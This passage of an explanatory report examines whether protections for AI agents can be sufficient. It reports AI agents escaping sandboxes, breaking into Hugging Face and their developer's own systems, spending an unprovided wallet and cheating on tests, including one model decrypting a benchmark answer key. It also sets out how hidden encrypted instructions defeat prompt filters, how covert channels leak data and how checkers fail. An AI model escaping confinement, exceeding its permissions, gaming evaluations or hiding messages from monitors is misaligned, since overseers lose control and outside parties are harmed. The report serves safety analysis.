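*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the reduction to superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than the best human minds. The machine runs a program R on an input D, which represents the state of the world. In the paper, the machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a function that always predicts harm correctly. The script above, with the deletion replaced by a routine that harms humans, shows that no such function exists.

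That proof is about all programs, whereas a superintelligent machine would run only one. To apply the proof to that one program, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any other program and that D can contain any program and its input. Predicting what R does with every possible D is then as hard as predicting every program. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary coding agent with a shell. It can write and run any program, so no checker can correctly predict the effects of everything it might run.

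The theorem's definition of "containable" requires that a machine's harmful actions can be blocked without blocking its harmless ones. Disconnecting the machine from the world does not count as containment, because it prevents both. The theorem therefore rules out perfect sorting of harmful from harmless behaviour, which no automatic reviewer offers, but it does not rule out a boundary that is stricter than necessary.

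The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which presented the result to the public, quotes coauthor Iyad Rahwan as saying that the result in effect "makes the containment algorithm unusable". The paper is more cautious, accepting approximate solutions and concluding that, at best, an arbitrarily small but positive error rate would remain.

### Ways around the limit and what they cost

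A checker can avoid approving any harmful program by refusing whatever it cannot prove safe within a set time, but it will then also refuse some safe programs. If it refused only 100 safe programs, adding those 100 to a list of exceptions would produce a perfect checker, which is impossible. The same argument works for any finite number, so a checker that never approves a harmful program must refuse infinitely many safe ones.

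The proof does not require the harmless programs that a checker refuses to be ones anyone wants to run. In practice, though, refusals can block a lot of useful work. Wu and colleagues' reviewer, for example, blocked most of the harmless commands when it could not see their effects. Asking the user instead of refusing blocks less work but brings back habitual approval.

Another way around the limit is to restrict what the agent can run. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that engineers regularly predict what particular programs will do and have proved an operating system correct. It argues that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restricting a superintelligence's programs and inputs, because they think problems such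 as epidemics and climate change require a general-purpose machine that takes the whole world as its input.

Each position is reasonable for a different kind of agent. An office agent can often work with plans written in a small language that has no open-ended loops, which lets software verify some properties of a plan before it runs. CaMeL's restricted form of Python is a step in this direction. To work this way, a coding agent would have to give up its shell and language interpreters, so it could not even run a project's tests. CSER also concedes that a complex program can be unpredictable in practice even when it is predictable in principle.

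No procedure can determine for every command whether it will write outside the project folder. A sandbox does not need to predict this, because the kernel can block every such write when a program attempts it. This also blocks some legitimate work, and a command that fails halfway may leave a half-finished change behind. Sandboxing works only for harms that the kernel can recognise in a single request, such as a write to a forbidden folder. It cannot catch a subtle error in the code the agent was asked to write.

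### Predicting where a right will end up

Someone who gives an agent a right may want to know whether later grants could pass it to a person or program that should never have it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that this question is undecidable in general.

Their model is a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject (such as a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file), and subjects count as objects too. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Only commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. Each operation adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another subject the right to read the file.

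A command leaks a right if it enters the right in a cell that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for that right if some sequence of commands can lead to a leak, and safe otherwise. Many leaks in this sense are intentional, such as sharing a file, so before checking whether a matrix is safe, a user should remove everyone they trust not to pass the right on.

The proof shows that such a system can imitate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite set of states. In the matrix, each tape cell becomes a subject that "owns" the next one. Each subject holds a right over itself that represents its cell's symbol, and the subject under the head holds a second right over itself that represents the machine's state. The matrix below represents a tape that reads W,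 X, Y, Z, with the head on X and the machine in state q.

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | own | | |
| s₂ | | X, q | own | |
| s₃ | | | Y | own |
| s₄ | | | | Z, end |

Suppose that when the machine reads X in state q, it writes Y, moves left and switches to state p. The corresponding command checks that X and q are in the same cell, deletes both, and enters Y there and p in the cell for s₁. When the head moves past the end of the tape, a command creates a new subject. If the machine reaches its final state, the right that represents this state appears in the matrix for the first time. Anyone who could always decide whether that right can leak could therefore solve the halting problem.

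Harrison and colleagues also showed that, for some fixed set of commands, no procedure can decide safety for every starting matrix. This matters for companies whose agents can start sub-agents and give them rights, because their systems allow unlimited new subjects and have commands that depend on existing rights, which are the main ingredients of the proof. A particular company's rules may still be analyzable. Harrison and colleagues wrote that the result should not discourage people who verify operating systems, but that they would have to study restricted or individual cases.

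They hoped for a test like one that designers of programming languages use to check a grammar for ambiguity. Any grammar that passes is unambiguous, though a grammar that fails may be unambiguous too, and most programming languages pass. They could not find a test for access rights that covered a similarly useful class of systems.

### Systems in which the question is decidable

Some restrictions make safety decidable, but each gives something up.

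| Restriction | Is safety decidable? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Each command performs only one operation | Yes | No command can create a file and also make someone its owner |
| No command can create anything | Yes, but probably only in exponential time | No new files or sub-agents |
| No command can delete or destroy anything | No | Nobody can withdraw a right |
| The take-grant rules | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size | No conditions on a transfer |

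Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and corrected a faulty assumption in the original proof for the one-operation case. In this case, an outside tester who finds a leak can prove it by listing the steps. Harrison and colleagues thought it likely that no method guarantees a short proof of safety, so a supplier may have no comparably easy way to show that there are no leaks. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* shows that systems without deletion, where rights only accumulate, are no easier to analyse.

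Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the take-grant model in 1976, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*. In this model, a subject with the "take" right over another can acquire any right the other holds, and a subject with the "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own. Suppose a coordinating agent has the take right over a deployment agent, which can change live software, and the grant right over a support agent, which reads customers' emails. The coordinator can then take the right to change live software and grant it to the support agent. If every party is a subject that can act, a right can spread along any chain of take and grant links, whichever way they point. Checking whether a right can reach a given agent is therefore fast, because a program only has to follow the links.

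This analysis assumes that everyone cooperates in passing the right on. It also cannot represent a rule that a transfer needs two people's approval or expires after an hour, so it may report leaks that such a rule would prevent. An administrator who accepts these false alarms gets a definite answer.

An even easier approach is to let rights only shrink. If each new agent can receive only rights that its creator holds, and agents have no other way to pass rights on, then no descendant can hold a right that the first agent lacked. This holds for any number of sub-agents, and nobody has to search for exceptions. An agent that needs more access must ask a person, which takes time. The rule does not cover influence without a transfer of rights, such as the support agent's tickets.

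### The confinement problem

A program that may read a file can also pass on what it has read. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program sending the data to its owner. He sorted the possible routes into three kinds:

- Storage channels are files and other records that the program can write and someone else can read.
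- Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as its bill.
- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended for communication, such as how much the program slows the computer down.

Covert channels are difficult to close because even a tiny effect can carry information. A program can send a message by varying its workload, which changes the speed of other programs on the same machine, and one of those programs can measure the change. Noise from other activity slows the channel, but the sender can still get the message through reliably with a suitable error-correcting code.

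Lampson treated confinement as a constraint on a program's run. This does not require predicting what the program will do, so the halting problem does not prevent it. A program that keeps no memory between runs and never calls another program cannot leak information, but he considered such isolation impractical because even reading a file involves the operating system. A more practical rule is that a confined program may call only programs that the customer trusts or that are also confined.

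Lampson proposed that the customer determine everything that enters legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could calculate the bill in advance from published prices, and the operating system could hold the program to a fixed pace. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing covert channels this way would slow systems down unreasonably, but that closing the other channels would take few resources. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

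A rate limit protects large files much better than small secrets. At one bit per second, a gigabyte would take more than 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes. This is another reason to keep keys out of the sandbox, even if its covert channels are very slow.

Lampson thought confinement might be feasible, but doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. For an AI agent, the legitimate channels are probably the greater concern, because the user wants its emails, reports and code to reach other people. A 300-word email has an enormous number of acceptable wordings, and the choice among them can carry a hidden message even if every sentence looks normal. Users could close this channel completely only by choosing the wording themselves, which would defeat much of the purpose of having the agent write the email.

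### Hidden messages that no filter can find

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom of wording to prove limits on filters for language models. A language model usually chooses each word at random from a set of likely ones. Ball and colleagues designed a way of choosing words that lets anyone with the same model recover the random bits used to choose them from the finished text. Well-encrypted messages look like random bits, so an encrypted instruction can replace those bits, and the text still looks like any other text from that model.

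Their main theorem concerns a prompt filter, a program that reads each prompt and rejects the harmful ones before they reach the model. For any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model, and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The harmful prompt contains a hidden instruction, and solving the puzzle gives the key to it. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not.

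The puzzle in the proof is to compute

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large primes and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the only known way is to square r and take the remainder t times in a row. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes p and q and can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For a toy case with p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and arrives at 16. The maker reduces 2^10 = 1,024 to 24 and finds that 2^24 also leaves a remainder of 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

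Ball and colleagues proved four further results, each with its own assumption.

| Setting | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker and the model share a secret key | Any that run in polynomial time, which roughly means any practical filter | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| The model has a public key, which the filter knows too | Any that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption |
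| The filter reads the model's output | Any efficient one, even if it runs longer than the model | Time-lock puzzles, and harm that is itself hard to recognise |
| The filter rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them | Efficient ones limited to a certain class of edits | A hidden watermark that survives those edits |

Each of these theorems states that filtering fails for at least one model. The models in the proofs search every prompt for a hidden instruction and carry it out. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, someone exploited a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case to steal more than $60 million through programs on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't show that any current model behaves this way.

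The main theorem would not apply if a company used a filter as powerful as the model. This would roughly double the computing required, and Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would then make sure the filter itself was safe. Rewriting prompts heavily enough would destroy a hidden message, but it could also change what the user asked for.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. For agents, this applies to protections that judge text, such as scanners for injected instructions and automatic reviewers. These can catch a great deal but cannot guarantee anything about a model that might be working against them. The conclusion does not extend to every outside control. A hidden instruction to delete a branch on the server still fails if the agent's token lacks the right to do so. Ball and colleagues also note that filtering outputs is trivial when harm is easy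 to recognise, so their result on outputs matters for work that nobody can easily judge, such as their example of a business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain clients.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

If someone found a fast way to factor n, a filter could use the puzzle maker's shortcut, and the puzzle in the proof would no longer work. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not say which systems were affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The puzzle uses the same kind of number as RSA, so it may well be vulnerable, although neither company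 has confirmed this.

The theorem would probably still hold with a different puzzle. Ball and colleagues mention newer time-lock puzzles based on Learning With Errors, a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Anthropic published results on lattices in November, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, describes a new attack on some versions of this problem. The attack needs a large quantum computer, and Anthropic found no improvement for ordinary computers, so it would not help a filter on ordinary hardware. Other results in the collection strengthened the case for lattices without special structure.

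More assumptions may prove false. Prince told Nolan (2026), in *'This isn't over'*, that this was only the start of what AI would do to the mathematics behind internet security. One of the filtering results would hold even then, because a version of it needs no unproved assumption. If the attacker and the model share a random secret as long as the instruction, the attacker can hide a single harmful prompt with a one-time pad, which combines each bit of the message with a bit of the secret. Neither faster computers nor better mathematics would help a filter detect that prompt.

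## Practical arguments that some harm will always get through

The theorems about checkers and filters rely on extreme cases, such as a model that searches every prompt for a hidden message. Four other arguments for expecting some harm, however good the protections are, are based on ordinary work with agents.

### Harm inside what the user authorised

If the user's request is itself harmful, even an automatic reviewer that never makes a mistake will let the action through.

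Anthropic's phishing exercise shows how harm can get through. An employee received an email that looked like ordinary collaboration, asking "can you run this for me?" with a prompt ready to paste. Given that prompt, Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result does not show how often such tricks work in general. Anthropic does not expect better judgement to solve the problem, because it thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

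The prompt remained a risk after the exercise. When staff shared it in the company's internal chat, someone pointed out that some internal agents read that chat. The team added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

The best reply is that limits on an agent's files and network access work regardless of what anyone intends. Anthropic's conclusion that only such limits would have worked is slightly too strong, because auto mode's rule against sending private data to outsiders applies even when the user asks the agent to send it. But a model enforces that rule, and the model can miss violations.

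Limits on an agent's reach protect only things its task does not need, because any right that allows a useful task also allows a harmful version of it. Suppose a fraudster poses as a firm's regular supplier and sends the bookkeeper new bank details. The bookkeeper believes the message and tells an agent to update the supplier's record and pay an $8,000 invoice. The agent needs access to the records and the bank for its normal work, and the fraudulent payment uses the same access. The firm can phone the supplier before accepting new details and hold the first payment to any new account. These checks will stop many frauds, and a spending limit will cap the losses from the rest, but some money will still go to the wrong people, as it did when bookkeepers made the payments themselves.

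### Limits that nobody stated

Someone who asks an agent to tidy a desktop does not add that the family photos must survive, because it seems too obvious. People often notice such a limit only after someone breaks it. A reviewer cannot reliably enforce a limit that appears in neither the request nor anything else it reads, and a more capable model would lack the same information. Nearly all the out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded on AmPermBench broke a limit of this kind. They also tested ten reviewer settings on the original requests. The setting that best distinguished authorised from out-of-scope actions still missed 29% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 30% of the authorised ones.

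Users can state what the agent may change instead of listing everything they want to forbid. Everything else is then off limits, including things they never thought of. For example, "Move only the screenshots" protects the photos without mentioning them. These scope statements cut the products' miss rates to between 8% and 26%, and eight statements were enough for all 128 tasks. Those tasks differed in only a few respects, such as the owner and the environment, so ordinary work would probably need more statements.

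Even a correct scope statement is incomplete. It specifies which objects the agent may change, but usually not what the result should be like. An agent that may edit only a firm's product pages can still publish a price the firm has not announced. The user may also not know that an old draft is the only copy of something a colleague needs for an audit, and would have excluded the draft if they had known. Users can easily leave out other people's interests too. The user whose assistant booked gym classes had no reason to mention the customer it removed from the waiting list.

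Yang and colleagues recommend asking the user when the scope is uncertain, but they did not measure how often this would interrupt the work. If an agent asks about every possible limit, users will start approving its requests out of habit. Some limits will therefore stay unstated, so undo mechanisms and narrow rights have to contain the harm when an agent breaks one.

### Small chances over many actions

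The invented firm's chance of a large loss is one case of a general formula. If each action has a chance *p* of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 1/100,000 and n = 100,000, this gives about 63%. The firm's single agent took ten years to reach this figure, but a company with 100 such agents would reach it in about five weeks. The table also shows the result for agents that are 100 times safer.

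| Number of actions | Chance of a failure if p is 1 in 100,000 | Chance of a failure if p is 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 10,000,000 | Practically 100% | 63% |

The safer agents can carry out 100 times as many actions before the company faces the same risk. But the company would need to see about 30 million actions without a failure to be 95% confident that the agents were that safe.

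Attackers can also deliberately make repeated attempts. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts by an adaptive attacker. For 100 attempts, the formula gives 9.5% if the single-attempt rate is 0.1%, and 5.8% if it is 0.06%, which rounds to 0.1%. Repetition alone could therefore account for the increase.

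If failures come in clusters, a year without any becomes more likely, but the expected number is still n × p, which is one in the worked example.

The formula does not account for the size of each failure. Suppose the firm enforces the earlier $10,000 spending limit. Over 100,000 actions, the chance of five or more failures is about 0.4%, and the firm's reserve would cover even those. Without the limit, the firm has a 63% chance of a loss that would bankrupt it. The limit makes failures affordable without preventing any of them. Since failures can cluster, the firm should also limit total daily spending.

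The spending limit might fail too. If it failed in one out of every 1,000 cases where the firm needed it, the chance of a ruinous loss over 100,000 actions would be 0.1%, still far below 63%. A spending limit doesn't prevent leaks of patient records, so the firm would also have to limit how many records the agent can read.

### Routes that nobody thought to forbid

Limits on an agent's reach and spending work only if the agent cannot get around them. The argument from capability is therefore the most serious of the four, because it could undermine the replies to the other three. Anthropic writes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. In one case, a Claude model worked out which benchmark it was being tested on and decrypted the answer key.

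OpenAI's 2026 disclosures are the strongest evidence for this argument. In July, according to the broadcaster DW, the company announced that its models had escaped from a test environment with limited internet access and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report in August. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), more than one agent took part in the break-in. Agents had also hacked parts of OpenAI's own systems to cheat on tests or gain more freedom of movement.

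*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 incidents by 16 October. Like the Medicare breach, most took place in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked its request. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both models questioned in their written reasoning whether they should go ahead, so they had considered these limits even if nobody had stated them. The second model decided that the money was "effectively abandoned".

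Greater capability only partly explains these incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies largely blamed minor operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and tasks so difficult that the agents resorted to cheating. Training may also have contributed. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that cheating becomes more likely when a grader misses it and rewards it. OpenAI has since improved its grading, blocked live internet access during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such runs.

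Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. A later search of roughly 481 million found no others of similar severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but four in 481 million can't be treated as a failure rate, because many of those runs gave the model no comparable opportunity.

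### Anthropic's tests in weakened sandboxes

To compare models fairly, researchers have to give them the same opportunities. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. Each model gets routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside it that would help finish the task. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* ("Anthropic launches the Siren honeypot system"; 杨, 2026) reports that the test uses 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The tasks include pressures such as urgency, but never authorise the model to use anything outside the sandbox. A sound sandbox around the flawed one protects real systems.

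Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the newer model was also better at finding vulnerabilities. These results are the best reply to the argument from capability, because they show that a model can become better at finding a way out while becoming less likely to use it.

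The published figures cover three kinds of behaviour. In the table, "newest models" means the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2.

| Behaviour | Mythos 5 | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reached outside the sandbox, or tried to | At least 39%, since using something requires reaching it | 21–32% |
| Used something from outside | 39% | 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 |
| Used it without reasonable authorisation | 25.8% | 0.6–1.6% |

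Much of the improvement seems to be in what models do after they find a gap. Mythos 5.2 still reached outside in at least a fifth of scenarios, but if the figures cover the same runs, it used what it found there in no more than about 15% of those cases.

These rates probably overstate the danger in normal use, because the scenarios are tempting and the models ran without the safeguards of the released products. But Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company also has not fully established why its newer models improved, so it cannot be sure that the next one will behave as well. The tests covered only Claude models, so they do not show whether OpenAI's models have improved.

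Simple measures made models reach outside the sandbox 68–96% less often. Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits in the standing instructions and told the model to stop and report when it lacked permission. When Anthropic also added auto mode and a tool for reporting flaws, unauthorised use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

A test result of 0% does not rule out failures over repeated use. If a model passed 1,700 independent scenarios without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.18% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 similar situations would be over 80%. 杨 also reports Anthropic's warning that these measures do not replace configuring the sandbox properly and fixing its flaws. Administrators should therefore remove valuable credentials from the machine, so that an agent that escapes the sandbox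 finds little it can use.

### Accepting a residual risk

Anthropic and OpenAI both release agents while acknowledging that some will cause harm. Anthropic writes that "some risk will always remain" but that more is lost by not using agents as they become able to do the work of a person or a team. It therefore considers deployment justified as long as something limits the possible damage. It has sometimes decided against a release on these grounds, as in April 2026, when it judged the potential damage from Claude Mythos Preview too great to ship the model.

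Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the remaining risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. Revising the rating was more honest than leaving it unchanged, but a customer can't calculate an expected loss from "low". The rating also covers only catastrophes, so it doesn't show how often an agent might delete the wrong folder.

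Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security" and that they do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees. They add that it is not meant to protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions. They still aim, in the long term, to trust agents with the same permissions as employees.

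The comparison with employees is reasonable up to a point. Employers also give people access without proof that they will never misuse it, and rely on limited rights, records and insurance. But unlike most employees, an agent can make thousands of changes in a few minutes, and a thousand copies of it can all share the same fault. An agent with an employee's permissions may therefore need stricter limits on how much it can do in a given time.

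### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reach a stricter conclusion. They describe five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what values |
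| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

Mitchell and colleagues examine how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. They find that it makes agents more helpful in some respects but increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may cause breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify this risk, and recommend semi-autonomous agents over which people keep some control.

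In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by checking different warning systems against each other. This example supports human control when people have independent information and take the time to use it. It is weaker support for ordinary approval prompts, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

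The proposal defines full autonomy in two ways, and how much it would forbid depends on which definition applies. The table of levels counts any agent that writes and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include Claude Code and Codex even in a sandbox. The main text defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, a coding agent in a sound sandbox is not fully autonomous, because someone else has set its constraints. The second definition is more practical because an agent that cannot run its own code cannot test its work, and a sandbox preserves much of the control that Mitchell and colleagues want. But the Hugging Face break-in began in an environment that was supposed to be constrained, so a developer also has to show that the constraints hold.

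Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some people want fully autonomous systems in order to study human intelligence, correct human errors or help solve problems such as climate change. They reply that even artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities, should remain under some human control, but this leaves open how much control is enough.

### What counts as sufficient

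These conclusions differ partly because people mean different things by "sufficient" protection. For example, the automatic reviewer at the invented company with production agents lets about 31 dangerous actions through each year, but a sandbox and a narrow token keep the total damage to $7,600.

If protection must prevent all harm to be sufficient, this company's protection fails 31 times a year. All four practical arguments hold against this standard, as does the undecidability argument if the company expects a checker to judge every command correctly. The company could meet the standard only by giving the agents no rights that anyone could misuse, which would leave them able to do very little.

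If protection is sufficient when the benefits outweigh the remaining losses, the company passes as long as its agents save it more than $7,600 a year after running costs. Anthropic's case for deployment uses a similar standard but also requires that something limit the worst outcome. The company meets that condition only if the sandbox and token actually restrict the agents. If one agent escaped and found a login for production, the $7,600 loss estimate would be far too low.

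Mitchell and colleagues consider protection sufficient only if people can still overrule the agent. A low average loss would not satisfy them if nobody could stop the agent when it went wrong. The company could meet this standard by ensuring that the agents cannot control the sandbox's settings or the revocation of the token. That would not be enough if running self-written code already counts as full autonomy.

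Whether protections are sufficient also depends on who bears the loss. A company can accept $7,600 of damage to its own files, but it cannot accept a risk on behalf of someone who has never heard of its agents. Hugging Face and Services Australia had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, so the benefits to OpenAI could not make the protections sufficient for them.
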